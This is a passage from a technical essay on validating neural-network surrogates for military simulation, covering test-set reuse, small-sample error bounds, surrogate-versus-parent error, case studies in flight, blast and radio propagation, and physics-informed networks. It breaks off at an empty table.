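Developers can also use up a test set by choosing between models with it. A network with a 60% chance of predicting any given firing within tolerance has only a 13% chance of getting four firings right (0.6⁴). But if developers tested 20 such networks and their errors were independent, the chance that at least one would get all four right is 1 − (1 − 0.13)²⁰, or about 94%. Real candidates resemble one another, which lowers the figure, but the winner's perfect score is still partly luck. A developer could honestly report that the network had not trained on those firings, because no weights were adjusted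 on them.

Engineers often adjust a physics model until it agrees with the available firings, for example by changing a drag coefficient. If a surrogate network is then trained on that model's runs, the firings have influenced every training example, even though the training set contains no firings. Checking the network against those firings repeats a comparison that the engineers already tuned the physics model to pass.

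A team building an infrared scene generator may start from a pretrained network, which another company trained on a large collection of images, and then adjust it with military recordings. If that company has not published a list of its training images, validators cannot rule out that those images included their test images or others from the same site. Their best option is to test with images recorded after the company finished training.

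### Asking one test set too many questions

Repeated use can also make a test set unreliable, even if the developers never look at the individual records. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) demonstrated this in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. They generated 10,000 training records and 10,000 held-out records, each with 10,000 random attributes and a label chosen by coin toss, so no method could have a true accuracy above 50%. Their simulated analyst kept the attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets and combined the 500 strongest into a classifier, which scored over 63% on the held-out records.

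The size of the error follows from how the attributes were selected. Each had to correlate with the label by at least one standard error, 0.01, in the held-out set. Attributes that pass this filter by chance have an average correlation of about 0.015. The sum of 500 of them has a mean of about 7.6 towards the correct label and a standard deviation of √500, or about 22.4. If the sum is normally distributed, it falls on the correct side 63% of the time. Each of the 500 checks against the held-out set looked like good practice, but together they fitted the classifier to that set.

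Dwork and colleagues' remedy is an algorithm called Thresholdout, which controls the analyst's access to the held-out data. The analyst submits a question, such as what fraction of predictions fall within tolerance, and the algorithm computes the answer on both the training set and the held-out set. If the two answers are close, it returns only the training answer, so the analyst learns almost nothing about the held-out data. If they differ by more than a threshold with random noise added, it returns the held-out answer, also with noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget. It stops answering when the budget reaches zero. In the coin-toss experiment, it reported the classifier's accuracy correctly to within the chosen threshold of 0.04.

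Missile programmes have far too few firings to use Thresholdout. With the constants in Dwork and colleagues' theorem, answering 20 questions to within 0.1 at 95% confidence, on a budget of one, requires about 1.1 million records. Dwork and colleagues say that such values are not meant for direct use, and their experiment worked with 10,000 held-out records, but no missile programme has that many firings. Thresholdout is more plausible for radar sweeps or infrared images, though its guarantee assumes independent records, and 10,000 sweeps from a dozen flights are not independent.

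A simpler result in the same paper does help with small sets. If the answers given so far can be written in *k* bits, they can multiply the probability of a later false pass by at most 2ᵏ. Suppose a bad network has a 5% chance of passing a test on 12 firings. A contractor who learns only that the network failed has received one bit, so a second attempt has at most a 10% chance of a false pass. If the validators also disclose which of the 12 predictions failed, they reveal 12 bits and the multiplier is 4,096, which puts the bound above 100%, so it guarantees nothing. Developers can have the detailed list they want for fixing the network, but those firings should then count as training data.

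### Ways to keep some data clean

The easiest precaution is to split the data in larger blocks. Developers put each flight, or sortie, entirely in training or entirely in testing, so that no test sweep is nearly identical to a training sweep. If the simulator will represent places where nobody has recorded data, they should hold out whole sites. Kapoor and Narayanan describe a model that detected pneumonia in X-rays from one hospital but did not generalize to another, because the hospitals produced their images slightly differently. Clutter recorded at two ranges with different radars could differ in the same way. But holding out one site of four tests the network on only one new place, however many sweeps came from it. Splitting by sortie also doesn't account for dependence that the developers have not thought of, such as between missiles from the same production batch.

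Cross-validation lets developers make fuller use of a small data set. With 12 firings, they can train 12 networks, each on a different set of 11 firings, and test each network on the firing left out. If the firings took place in groups, they should leave out a whole group at a time. The result estimates how well the training procedure works, which is useful during development. It is weaker evidence about the network the contractor delivers, because that network has usually been trained on all 12 firings. Under the manual's rule, none of those firings can then be used to validate it. Cross-validation also does not solve the problem of using the same data repeatedly. Dwork and colleagues point out that it would not have prevented the error in their experiment.

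Having an independent party hold the test data keeps developers from looking at it. Organisers of machine-learning competitions already do this, keeping the test set hidden until the competition ends. For a military model, the operational test agency is the obvious holder, since it has to accredit the result anyway. But it would have to depart from normal practice. Under the Department of Defense manual, live validation data goes into a common database, owned by the programme, for distribution to everyone involved in validation. That helps people share evidence but would expose a secret test, so the sealed firing data needs separate storage and a log of who has opened it. Sealing can't help with data that engineers have already studied.

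Predicting the result of each live test in advance is the strongest protection, because nobody can train on a firing that has not happened. The manual calls for a repeated cycle of predicting, testing live and refining. The developers freeze a version of the network, and the validators record its prediction and the tolerance before the range fires the missile. If the tolerance were set afterwards, a 6-metre error might be accepted simply because the tolerance was chosen to fit it. The method is slow because a programme may fire only a few missiles a year. The developers will also want to refit the network after a bad result, and any data they use for refitting can no longer test the new version.

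Synthetic data are plentiful by comparison. A slower model can generate 10,000 new launches overnight, and these are the right test of whether a surrogate reproduces that model. Where live data are missing, the manual allows comparison with a higher-fidelity model, but it warns that the lack of live data may prevent accreditation in that part of the operating range. This caution is justified because generated launches reflect only the assumptions of the model that produced them. If its estimate of the burn time is wrong, all 10,000 launches will contain that error.

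I expect most programmes would get the most from scarce firings if developers cross-validated on older data, the test agency sealed any data nobody had yet used, and a prediction were recorded before every new firing.

### Twelve constructed firings

The constructed missile network shows how quickly clean data run out. Its developers have added the target's manoeuvre as an input and retrained the network on new runs of the parent model, which is still version 4. The air force obtained a small stock of the enemy missile from a third country and has fired 12 of them at target drones. The accreditation authority allows a difference of up to 3 metres between predicted and measured miss distance, and all 12 predictions fall within that limit. These details are invented, but the arithmetic applies to any test of this kind.

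Let *p* be the true rate at which the network's predictions fall outside tolerance. If the firings are independent and representative of the intended use, the chance that all *n* pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest *p* that still leaves a 5% chance of such a clean result is the 95% upper bound:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Firings, all within tolerance | 95% upper bound on the out-of-tolerance rate |
|---|---|
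| 4 | 53% |
| 12 | 22% |
| 59 | just under 5% |

The network could therefore be wrong more than one time in five, even though all 12 predictions were within tolerance. If one had fallen outside it, the bound on the error rate would have been 34%.

The validator then asks where version 4 of the parent came from. The assumption sheet correctly lists "no live firings" in the network's training data, but the parent's engineers had adjusted its drag coefficient to match eight of the 12 firings, so those eight cannot count. With only the remaining four, the upper bound on the network's error rate is 53%. A network that was wrong one time in five would have a 41% chance (0.8⁴) of passing all four.

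The developers could fairly object that this treats a prediction that is off by 10 centimetres the same as one that is off by 2.9 metres. Using the size of each error can give a tighter bound, but it requires assuming a shape for the error distribution. Four firings are too few to show whether large errors are rarer than that shape implies. Combining the live firings with simulated ones can also narrow the interval, provided the simulated ones can be trusted to some degree.

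Eight more firings, each predicted in advance by the same frozen version and each within tolerance, would bring the bound back to 22%. Getting it below 5% would take 55 more firings instead of eight, all without a failure, and the air force probably doesn't have that many missiles. All four clean firings took place above 8 kilometres, while the network's declared range of validity starts at 3. The 53% bound therefore applies only to launches above 8 kilometres, and the authority has no independent measurement for lower ones.

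## Validating neural models of flight, weapon effects and signal propagation

The clean firings in the constructed example can show that the missile network is wrong, but not why. A surrogate may copy its parent model badly, or it may copy the parent well while the parent misrepresents the real missile. If *f* is the surrogate's prediction, *g* the parent's prediction and *y* the measured result, then

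*f* − *y* = (*f* − *g*) + (*g* − *y*).

The first bracket is the copying error, which developers can measure by running the parent again. The second is the parent's own error, which they can find only by comparing the parent with measurements of the real system. More training runs or a larger network can reduce the copying error but not the parent's own error. Some networks learn directly from measurements and have no parent, so validators only need to compare them with the real system.

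### Checks that need no live data

Verification comes before validation. *Verification and Validation for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning* (Jakeman, Barba and colleagues, 2025) adapts the established practice for physics simulations to learned models and explains where it no longer works. An engineer checking a conventional solver refines its grid and confirms that the error shrinks at the theoretical rate. A slower rate suggests a bug or a grid that is still too coarse. Most neural networks have no known convergence rate, and their error often stops falling because training has converged to a mediocre solution.

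As a substitute, Jakeman and colleagues suggest that developers use a network with random weights to generate artificial data, then check that their training code can recover the known answers. Developers then train the real network several times, with different starting weights and different samples of the training data, and report how much the error varies. The usual check, a single error figure on held-out data, does not show how the error would change with more data or a larger network. The variation between training runs matters to a programme that refits its network every year, because one good result does not guarantee that the next version will be as good.

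The next step is to choose which parent runs to compare. Latin hypercube sampling divides the range of each input into as many equal intervals as there are runs and uses every interval once. In *Statistical Methods Development Work for M&S Validation*, Miller (2023) of the Institute for Defense Analyses, which advises DOT&E, notes that a diagonal line of points meets this definition but misses most combinations of inputs. He therefore recommends a design that also spreads the points well, for example by making the closest pair as far apart as possible. He also keeps three sets of runs: one to fit the model, one to choose between candidates, and one to use only at the end. Live firings are too scarce for this, but a parent model can usually supply all three sets.

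Analysts then look for errors that an average conceals. Two common averages are the mean absolute error (MAE) and the root-mean-square error (RMSE):

MAE = mean of |*e*|,  RMSE = √(mean of *e*²).

The RMSE gives large errors more weight than the MAE does because it squares them. If the errors follow a normal distribution centred on zero, the RMSE is about 1.25 times the MAE, and a much higher ratio points to a few very large errors. To find them, analysts can plot the errors against each input and make extra parent runs in the corners of the input space. They should also make extra runs wherever a small error would change the outcome, such as near the warhead's lethal radius.

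The last check concerns networks that predict the next state from the current one, then take that prediction as input for the following step. A chain of these predictions is called a rollout. *A Deep Surrogate Model for Robust and Generalizable Long-Term Blast Wave Prediction* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how errors build up in a rollout. The paper's network starts from a short sequence of true pressure fields, but after enough steps its input consists entirely of its own earlier outputs, and small early errors can grow.

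A simple model shows how much this depends on the system. Suppose each step adds a new error δ and multiplies the existing error by *a*. After *n* steps the error is

*e*ₙ = δ(*a*ⁿ − 1)/(*a* − 1),

or *n*δ if *a* is exactly 1. Over 280 steps, the error reaches about 50δ if *a* is 0.98, 280δ if *a* is 1, and 12,700δ if *a* is 1.02. All three networks would get the same score in a test of single steps. Validators therefore need rollouts as long as the longest engagement, run in closed loop, with the autopilot, guidance system or opponent reacting to the network's output as it will in use.

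### Measuring the distance from reality

None of these checks replaces live measurements, which Miller says validation always needs. Under US law, simulation alone does not count as adequate operational testing. Jakeman and colleagues note that data usually become scarcer as conditions move from those used for verification to those of the final application.

Repeated firings under the same conditions give scattered results, and so does a simulator that includes random variation. One way to compare them is to measure the area between the two cumulative distributions. Let *F*(*x*) be the fraction of simulated results at or below *x*, and *S*(*x*) the same fraction for live results. The area is

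*A* = ∫ |*F*(*x*) − *S*(*x*)| d*x*.

Suppose four simulated missiles reach 40, 42, 44 and 46 kilometres and four real ones reach 41, 43, 46 and 48. When the two lists are the same length, the area is the average gap between them after sorting, which here is (1 + 1 + 2 + 2)/4 = 1.5 kilometres. The area has the same units as the quantity being measured, so an authority can compare it directly with a tolerance.

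The area can be misleading when there are few live shots or when they took place under different conditions. With only four live shots from a normal distribution, even a perfect model would have an average area of about 0.6 standard deviations. If the four shots took place under different conditions, a model could predict 40, 42, 44 and 46 kilometres for launches that reached 46, 44, 42 and 40. The area would be zero, although every prediction was wrong. For shots under different conditions, analysts can instead find each live result's percentile in its own predicted distribution and check that the percentiles are spread evenly from 0 to 100.

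### Flight: an accurate copy of an imperfect parent

*Credibility Assessment of Machine Learning-Based Surrogate Model Predictions* (Kirsch, Rider and Fathi, Sandia National Laboratories, 2024) makes both comparisons for the NACA 0012, a symmetrical wing section for which NASA has compiled wind-tunnel data as a standard validation case. The parent model used computational fluid dynamics to calculate the flow of air around the wing on a grid. The network predicted the coefficients of lift and drag from the angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, and the Reynolds number, which compares the air's inertia with its viscosity.

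The parent supplied training runs at angles from −10 to 10 degrees and at Reynolds numbers of 2, 6 and 8.95 million. Kirsch and colleagues left out steeper angles because near 15 degrees the flow separates from the wing, which sharply changes the lift, and some of the simulations did not converge.

They first estimated the parent's numerical error by running it on three grids, each twice as fine as the one before. If *f*₁ is the result on the finest grid and *f*₂ the result on the middle one, the estimate is

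GCI = *F*ₛ |*f*₂ − *f*₁| / (2ᵖ − 1),

where *p* describes how quickly the results settle as the grid becomes finer and *F*ₛ is a safety factor of 1.25 or 3. This grid convergence index was generally below 0.001 for drag and below 0.01 for lift, with the highest values at the extreme angles.

The network reproduced its parent model very well. In cross-validation, its RMSE for the lift coefficient was about 0.0006, roughly a seventh of the 0.004 by which repeated wind-tunnel measurements differed. It agreed much less well with the wind-tunnel data. The error was below 20% over most of the range, except mainly near zero angle, where lift is so small that even a small error is a large percentage. The network's error closely followed the parent model's, and Kirsch and colleagues concluded that the network had inherited most of it. The cross-validation result alone would not have revealed this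 error.

They also estimated how much of the disagreement could be noise. Following a standard of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, with a term added for the surrogate, they calculated

*U* = √(*U*²num + *U*²input + *U*²exp + *U*²surr),

which combines uncertainty from the parent's grid, its inputs, the experiment and the network. If the difference between prediction and measurement is larger than *U*, the model itself is probably wrong. That was generally the case here. However, Kirsch and colleagues had no estimate for the input term and left it out, and the uncertainty bands around the network's predictions contained only some of the measurements. They suggest correcting the network for its consistent bias. A military programme could do the same, but under the training-data rule it would then need new measurements to validate the corrected version.

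The network was about as accurate at a Reynolds number of 4 million, for which it had no runs from the parent, as at the other three. This is encouraging for predictions between training points, but Kirsch and colleagues left predictions outside the training range for later work. The study's slides, *Credibility Assessment of Machine Learning-based Surrogate Model Prediction* (Kirsch, Fathi and Rider, 2024), include a datasheet recording the training data's origin, purpose and limitations, much like part of an assumption sheet.

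The aerofoil study tested each coefficient on its own, whereas a flight simulator uses such values thousands of times in sequence, which can turn a small error into instability. Suppose, with invented figures, that raising an aircraft's nose by one degree produces a moment coefficient of −0.002, which pushes the nose back down. A network that gives +0.001 instead is wrong by only 0.003, but it has the wrong sign, so the simulated nose keeps rising. An autopilot may hide the fault by constantly correcting it. Validators should therefore compare slopes as well as values, and check how much the autopilot moves the controls in the simulator and in real flight.

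### Flight: the launches missing from the average

A neural network can predict the result of a whole missile flight at once, without a rollout. In *Weapon Engagement Zone Maximum Launch Range Estimation Using a Deep Neural Network*, Dantas, Costa and colleagues (2021) trained one to predict the greatest distance from which a radar-guided missile would hit a target that did not manoeuvre. Its seven inputs described the altitude, speed and geometry of the two aircraft. The team, mostly from Brazilian military research institutes, chose 50,000 launches by Latin hypercube sampling and simulated them in about seven hours.

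On held-out launches, the MAE was 0.58 nautical miles (1.07 kilometres) and the RMSE was 1.10 nautical miles (2.04 kilometres), for ranges that averaged about 13 nautical miles. The coefficient of determination, *R*², was 0.99. Because *R*² is 1 minus the ratio of the squared errors to the squared deviations from the mean, it can be high simply because the ranges vary a great deal. The ratio of RMSE to MAE is more useful to an accreditor. It is 1.9, well above 1.25, so some errors must be much larger than the MAE.

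Dantas and colleagues had also removed the hardest cases before training. The simulator produced ranges of up to 40.87 nautical miles, but they treated everything above 33.28 as an outlier. They excluded launches that pilots would be unlikely to attempt, such as firing from 1,000 feet at a target at 45,000. This may be reasonable for a network meant to tell simulated pilots when to shoot. In a test simulator, however, an aircraft might survive by staying just beyond an enemy missile's longest reach, and the published errors do not cover launches at those ranges.

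For a later model, Dantas, Costa and colleagues (2025), in *PoKER*, simulated 10 million launches over about 40 days. The target turned by up to 180 degrees at 1.5 to 5 g, after a delay of 15 to 30 seconds. These runs contain the variety that the constructed missile network originally lacked. But the team dropped the target's g-load from the network's inputs because it correlated with the turn angle, so the network has to average over any variation in g-load that the angle does not explain.

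Neither study compared its simulated missile with live shots. The 2025 paper lists simplifications in the simulator that tests on held-out simulated launches could not reveal, including idealised pilots, constant weather and no missiles in poor condition. Access to the missile model is restricted, so most outside reviewers could not check it.

### Weapon effects: jumps that a smooth network blurs

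Blast, fragments and armour penetration involve sudden changes. Pressure jumps almost instantly when a shock front arrives, and a projectile either goes through a plate or does not. A network trained on squared error tends to smooth such jumps because the training pushes it towards averages. Suppose a front is equally likely to pass a sensor at 10 or 11 milliseconds, and the inputs do not determine which. At 10.5 milliseconds, the true pressure is either 20 megapascals or almost zero, but the network predicts 10, which matches neither case. A structural model given this blurred pulse would calculate the damage from a gentler, longer load.

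*Deep Learning-Based Prediction of High Explosive Induced Fluid Dynamics* (VanGessel and Pandya, 2025) describes neural networks that emulate DYSMAS, a physics code for underwater explosions. One network predicts the position of the shock front and the conditions there, and another does the same for the surface of the gas bubble. Neither reproduces the whole pressure field, which avoids the problem of representing the jump itself. Both networks take time as an input, so they can give the state at any moment without a rollout. This suits an explosion, because nobody controls it after detonation. A missile simulator cannot always do the same, because the target's later manoeuvres may depend on what the missile does.

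The data came from 1,000 DYSMAS runs with different explosive properties. VanGessel and Pandya used 800 runs for training, 100 for choosing a model and 100 for the final test. They kept each explosive's entire history in one set, so the test measured performance on explosives absent from the training data. The average percentage error was about 0.005% or less for every output. The networks were 4,025 times faster than DYSMAS, although they ran on a graphics processor and DYSMAS ran on an ordinary processor.

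That percentage is averaged over thousands of mostly calm moments, so it does not describe the extremes well. For pressure at the bubble's surface, the same predictions have an RMSE of 5.7 megapascals, or about 56 atmospheres, which is small compared with the highest pressures in the runs. VanGessel and Pandya found relatively larger errors at the highest pressures and suggested giving those cases more weight in training.

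The researchers state clearly that they tested the networks against DYSMAS and not against experiments. They argue that matching DYSMAS provides a strong foundation for real use because it has a long record of validation. The argument is good where the surrogate's conditions match those of the experiments used to validate DYSMAS, but it weakens as the conditions diverge. Every run used a ten-pound sphere of explosive at a depth of 15.24 metres in open water, and many of the 1,000 explosives were hypothetical. The tests therefore did not measure the error for a larger charge near the seabed or beside a hull.

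Blast in a city is harder to reduce to two moving surfaces, because waves reflect from buildings and bend around them. Jing and colleagues' network predicts the whole pressure field step by step. On building layouts that were not in its training data, *R*² stayed above 0.89 over 280 steps, while two earlier models of the same kind had horizons of 25 and 54 steps. The network was about a hundred times faster than conventional simulation. But *R*² over a whole field can remain high even if the predicted blast front reaches one building too late or too weakly. An accreditor interested in damage would want the errors in arrival time and peak pressure at each wall.

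When the output is either hit or miss, a different kind of model may work better. Haman and Miller (2022), in *Metamodeling Techniques for Verification and Validation of Modeling and Simulation Data*, recommend decision trees or nearest-neighbour models for simulators without random variation. A decision tree sorts cases with a series of yes-or-no rules, and a nearest-neighbour model copies the result of the most similar known case. Neither has to produce a value between hit and miss. Whichever model developers choose, validators can run the parent on both sides of the boundary and measure how far the surrogate's boundary is from the parent's. If a plate fails at 800 metres per second in the parent and at 850 in the surrogate, the surrogate gives the wrong result for every projectile between those speeds, even though its overall share of correct answers may still be high.

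### Propagation: new ground and new frequencies

Radar, jamming and data links depend on path loss, the fall in signal power between a transmitter and a receiver. Engineers measure it in decibels (dB), where every 10 dB is a factor of ten in power. Hills and buildings block or reflect signals, and the effect changes with frequency, so a neural network may fail when the simulator moves to a different place or radio band.

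Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Hybrid Analytical-Neural Residual Surrogate for Fast Radio Propagation Prediction*, trained a network using a set of 9,836 simulated signal maps, with a fifth held out for testing. The network produced each map in 11 milliseconds, compared with about 290 seconds for its parent, a detailed wave model. At 1.0 gigahertz, the frequency of the training data, the network's mean absolute error was 2.11 dB, against 3.40 dB for a standard image network. In open space, where power falls with the square of distance, an error of 2.11 dB corresponds to misjudging the distance by about 27%.

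At 1.8 gigahertz, without retraining, the error rose to 2.87 dB, equivalent to a 39% error in distance. Hu and colleagues calculated a rough answer from standard formulas, which include the frequency, and trained the network only to correct it. The error might have risen further if the network had predicted the whole signal. The terrain may be a more serious limitation. They intended the method for mountainous regions, but their artificial landscapes were 2 kilometres long, with ground heights between 0.1 and 36 metres. They compared the method with reality on one measured terrain profile, and report that the prediction followed the measured trend in path loss.

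In *Reciprocity-Aware Convolutional Neural Networks for Map-Based Path Loss Prediction*, Dempsey, Ethier and Yanikomeroglu (2025) trained their network on measurements rather than on another model's output. The British regulator Ofcom had collected the data by driving a receiver through six towns and cities and recording signals at six frequencies. The researchers trained the network on five places and tested it on the sixth, repeating the process until each place had served as the test. The RMSE averaged 7.35 dB, which in open space would mean getting the distance wrong by a factor of 2.3. Hu and colleagues reported a much smaller error, but they measured it against another model rather than against real signals.

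Dempsey and colleagues then swapped the two ends of every link. Path loss should be the same in both directions as long as the obstacles are passive and non-magnetic, so the original measurements still applied. The RMSE more than doubled, to 16.20 dB. In training, the transmitter had almost always been the higher antenna, and the receiver had been on a vehicle among buildings and trees. The network had apparently learned to base its predictions on obstacles near the receiver and neglect those near the transmitter. With the ends swapped, it underestimated the loss by 12.31 dB on average. A simulator with this fault could make a jammer on the ground seem far too effective against a receiver on a mast.

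Adding 500 reversed examples for each place, about 4% of the original training data, reduced the error on reversed examples to 7.76 dB without worsening ordinary predictions. The test needed no new measurements, so validators can apply it to any path-loss network and should do so early. The repaired network still has only one average error for very different links. *Heteroscedastic Neural Networks for Path Loss Prediction with Link-Specific Uncertainty* (2025) uses the same Ofcom data to predict an uncertainty for each link.

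Testing on whole places also gives a better idea of how much accuracy varies. In *Machine Learning-based Urban Canyon Path Loss Prediction using 28 GHz Manhattan Measurements* (2022), a standard formula had an average error of about 18 dB whether the test set consisted of whole streets or a random mixture of links, but the spread was 4.1 dB for whole streets and only 0.4 dB for the mixtures. Simulated engagements take place in particular locations, so the larger spread is the relevant one.

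If the intended use differs from the training conditions in several ways, validators can add the differences one at a time. *The First Indoor Pathloss Radio Map Prediction Challenge* (2025) tested submitted models first on unfamiliar buildings, then on unfamiliar buildings and frequencies, and finally on unfamiliar antenna patterns as well. An accreditor could do the same with terrain, frequency and antenna height to learn which change reduces accuracy.

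### Four long shots in the constructed example

In the constructed simulator, developers use the repaired missile network to calculate the missile's maximum range, the greatest distance from which it is predicted to pass within the lethal radius of its target. Over thousands of launches, the network's RMSE against its parent is 0.4 kilometres. The air force then fires four more missiles at drones out of range, and analysts use the radar tracks to work out the greatest distance from which each missile could have hit its drone. The parent's predictions are too short by 2, 1, 2 and 0 kilometres, an RMSE of √(9/4) = 1.5 kilometres. These figures are invented.

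If the network's copying errors average zero and are independent of the parent's errors, their squares add:

√(0.4² + 1.5²) ≈ 1.55 kilometres.

| Change to the constructed model | Copying error (km) | Parent error (km) | Combined error (km) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 1.5 | 1.55 |
| Perfect copy | 0 | 1.5 | 1.50 |
| Copying error doubled | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.70 |
| Parent error halved | 0.4 | 0.75 | 0.85 |

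A perfect copy would therefore reduce the combined error by only 50 metres. This assumes the two errors are independent, which there is reason to doubt, because a network that smooths out the longest ranges will predict too little there, where this parent also falls short. If the errors stayed in proportion, the total would be 1.9 kilometres if they always pointed the same way and 1.1 if they always opposed each other. The parent's error would be the larger of the two in either case.

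The four shots also show why a standard significance test is a poor basis for acceptance. The parent's average shortfall is 1.25 kilometres, but with so few shots the 95% confidence interval is wide, from −0.3 to 2.8 kilometres. Because the interval includes zero, the difference between the parent and the real missile is not statistically significant, even though the data are also compatible with a shortfall of nearly 3 kilometres. If the authority will tolerate an average error of 1 kilometre, the shots do not support acceptance, because the whole interval would have to lie within that limit.

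The direction of the error also matters, because if the real missile flies farther than the simulated one, an aircraft just outside the predicted range will survive in the simulator but may be shot down in combat. The engineers should look first at the parent's motor and drag models. If they correct anything, they will have to generate the training data again. At three minutes a run, 100,000 launches would take 20 processors a little over ten days.

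## Building physical laws into learned models

Retraining on a corrected parent model helps the constructed missile network only in the region the new runs cover. To justify using it beyond that region, developers can build physics into the model. They can penalise the network in training whenever it violates a physical equation, design it so that it cannot violate a particular law, or keep an engineered model and train the network only to correct it.

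### A penalty for breaking the equation

Raissi, Perdikaris and Karniadakis (2017), in *Physics Informed Deep Learning (Part I)*, introduced physics-informed neural networks, which learn from an equation as well as from data. Take a missile coasting level after its motor has burned out. Its speed *v* obeys

d*v*/d*t* = −*kv*²,

where *k* combines the air density with the missile's drag coefficient, frontal area and mass. A network receives the time *t* and returns an estimated speed *v̂*(*t*). Its loss has two terms:

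*L*(*w*) = (1/*N*) Σᵢ (*v̂*(*t*ᵢ) − *v*ᵢ)² + λ(1/*M*) Σⱼ (d*v̂*/d*t*(*t*ⱼ) + *kv̂*(*t*ⱼ)²)²

The first term is the usual squared error against *N* measured speeds. The second adds up the squared *residual*, the amount by which the network's output fails to satisfy the equation, at *M* chosen moments called collocation points. The weight λ sets how much the equation counts relative to the data. Software can calculate d*v̂*/d*t* from the network's formula, so a collocation point needs no measurement, which is useful for a programme with only 12 firings.

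A low loss means that the residual is small on average at the collocation points. The residual may still be much larger at any one of them, and the loss does not limit it anywhere else. Krishnapriyan, Gholami and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing possible failure modes in physics-informed neural networks*, warn that even a large training set "does not guarantee" that the network will obey the equation. Changing λ did not solve the problem, because a higher λ made the network harder to train and a lower one led to solutions that violated the equation.

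The residual can still be useful after training, and *Certified machine learning* (2022) uses it to estimate a finished network's error. By a standard result for equations of this type, if the residual never exceeds ε and the starting speed is right, the error after time *t* is at most

ε(*e*^(Λ*t*) − 1)/Λ,

where Λ limits how sharply the acceleration changes with speed. If Λ is 0.05 per second, a residual of 0.1 metres per second squared allows an error of up to 12.8 metres per second after 40 seconds. An accreditor could use such a bound, but it requires the largest residual anywhere in the flight, which a sample of moments cannot establish. It also measures the distance from the equation's solution, and the real missile may follow a different equation.

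### Training failures and recent repairs

Krishnapriyan and colleagues tested these networks on simple equations with known answers, including the convection equation, which moves a pattern along at a constant speed β without changing its shape. Once β exceeded 10, the error was close to 100%. On a problem combining a chemical reaction with diffusion, it reached 93%. A different training schedule found the right answers, so the networks were large enough to represent them. Starting with a slow pattern and raising the speed in stages reduced the error at β = 30 from 90% to 2%.

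Later work disagrees about the cause. *FP64 is All You Need* (2025) attributes it to rounding, which at ordinary 32-bit precision makes slow progress look like none, so the training software stops early. The paper claims that 64-bit precision fixes this. He and Yuan (2026), in *Neither Precision Nor Architecture Alone*, tested 64-bit precision at β = 50 with five random starting points, counting an error below 5% as success. Successes rose only from none to one. That count slightly understates the improvement, since four of the five errors fell from at least 80% to 8% or less, but the fifth stayed at 74%.

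He and Yuan also tested an alternative remedy, a different architecture trained with an extra penalty for disagreement between overlapping predictions. It succeeded in two of five runs at 32 bits and three of five at 64, though one of the 64-bit runs had an error of 129%. The papers that proposed the two remedies had each reported only one starting point per configuration. A contractor who does the same could present a lucky run without being dishonest.

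Andersen and Matsubara (2026), in *PINNs Failure Modes are Overfitting*, plotted the equation's residual between collocation points and found that in failed networks it was small at the points but large elsewhere. Even 64-bit training failed on a wave equation when they cut the grid from about 10,000 points to 144. Their fix adds a penalty on the slope of the residual, which discourages the network from satisfying the equation only at isolated points. On convection at β = 50, combining this penalty with 64-bit precision gave an error of about 0.0005% with 800 points, compared with a published 64-bit result of 0.7% with 10,403 points.

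This is a large improvement, but the test equations were one-dimensional. For an accreditor, the diagnostic is the more widely applicable result. Validators can compare the residual at thousands of new points with the residual at the training points, which requires almost no computation and no live data. A wide gap is grounds for rejection, whichever theory of the cause is correct.

### Laws that the network cannot break

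A hard constraint is part of the network's structure, so it holds for every input. *Enforcing Analytic Constraints in Neural-Networks Emulating Physical Systems* (2019) adds fixed layers after the trainable ones, which make the output satisfy the law to within the computer's rounding error. If the law has the form *Cy* = *b*, one such layer replaces the network's output *y* with the nearest output that obeys it:

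*y*′ = *y* − *C*ᵀ(*CC*ᵀ)⁻¹(*Cy* − *b*)

Suppose a warhead's case has a mass of 10 kilograms and a network predicts the total mass of its small, medium and large fragments as 0.2, 5 and 7.8 kilograms. These sum to 13, so the layer subtracts 1 from each and returns −0.8, 4 and 6.8. The total is now correct, but the small fragments have negative mass. *Neural equilibria for long-term prediction of nonlinear conservation laws* (2025) identifies this weakness in its simplest construction and offers another that also keeps quantities positive. *Guaranteeing Conservation of Integrals with Projection in Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2025) applies projection to physics-informed networks, which ordinarily use a penalty that enforces conservation only approximately.

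Hamiltonian neural networks conserve a quantity in a different way. Greydanus, Dzamba and Yosinski (2019), in *Hamiltonian Neural Networks*, train a network to produce a single number *H* from position *q* and momentum *p*, then derive the motion from its slopes:

d*q*/d*t* = ∂*H*/∂*p*,  d*p*/d*t* = −∂*H*/∂*q*

It follows that d*H*/d*t* = (∂*H*/∂*q*)(∂*H*/∂*p*) − (∂*H*/∂*p*)(∂*H*/∂*q*) = 0, whatever the weights are. In one example, a frictionless mass on a spring, an ordinary network's path spirals inwards as though energy were leaking away, while the Hamiltonian network's does not. But *H* is learned, and although it resembles energy, it need not equal the real energy. A coasting missile also loses energy to drag, so this design would enforce the wrong law unless the developers added drag separately. *Deconstructing the Inductive Biases of Hamiltonian Neural Networks* (2022) finds that these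 networks generalise well because of an implicit second-order structure, roughly the assumption that forces change velocity and velocity changes position, rather than because of conservation.

Hard constraints help with accreditation because engineers can verify them by reading the code, as they would with a conventional model. In the constructed missile network, developers could have the network output a number *z* and set the drag to *e*ᶻ, which is always positive. The missile could then never gain energy after burnout in still air, apart from small errors in the simulator's time steps. That entry on the assumption sheet would no longer have to rely on a sample of 1,000 paths. However, the constraint only guarantees that the drag is positive, so the drag could still be half its true value.

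A network that obeys physical laws can still be wrong, as work on climate modelling shows. *Towards Physically-consistent, Data-driven Models of Convection* (2020) compares a penalty with a hard constraint for enforcing these laws in networks that represent rising air and cloud. With the penalty, there was a trade-off between accuracy and obeying the laws. The hard constraint conserved mass, energy and radiation to machine precision, with accuracy competitive with an unconstrained network's. Both types of network still failed in climates absent from their training data.

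### Keeping the engineered model

In a hybrid model, an engineered model makes the main prediction and a network adds a correction. *NeuroBEM* (Bauersfeld, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2021) describes one for a small four-rotor drone. The engineered part calculates the thrust and drag of each rotor from the airflow over its blades. The network uses the last 50 milliseconds of motion and motor speeds to predict the forces that this calculation omits, such as those from one rotor's wake hitting another. The data came from 96 real flights at up to 65 kilometres per hour.

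To test extrapolation, Bauersfeld and colleagues retrained the models using only flight at up to 5 metres per second and tested them over the full range of speeds. The path error below is the difference between the simulated and real paths for an ellipse flown at an average of 15 metres per second.

| Model | Force error (N) | Torque error (Nm) | Path error on the fast ellipse (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
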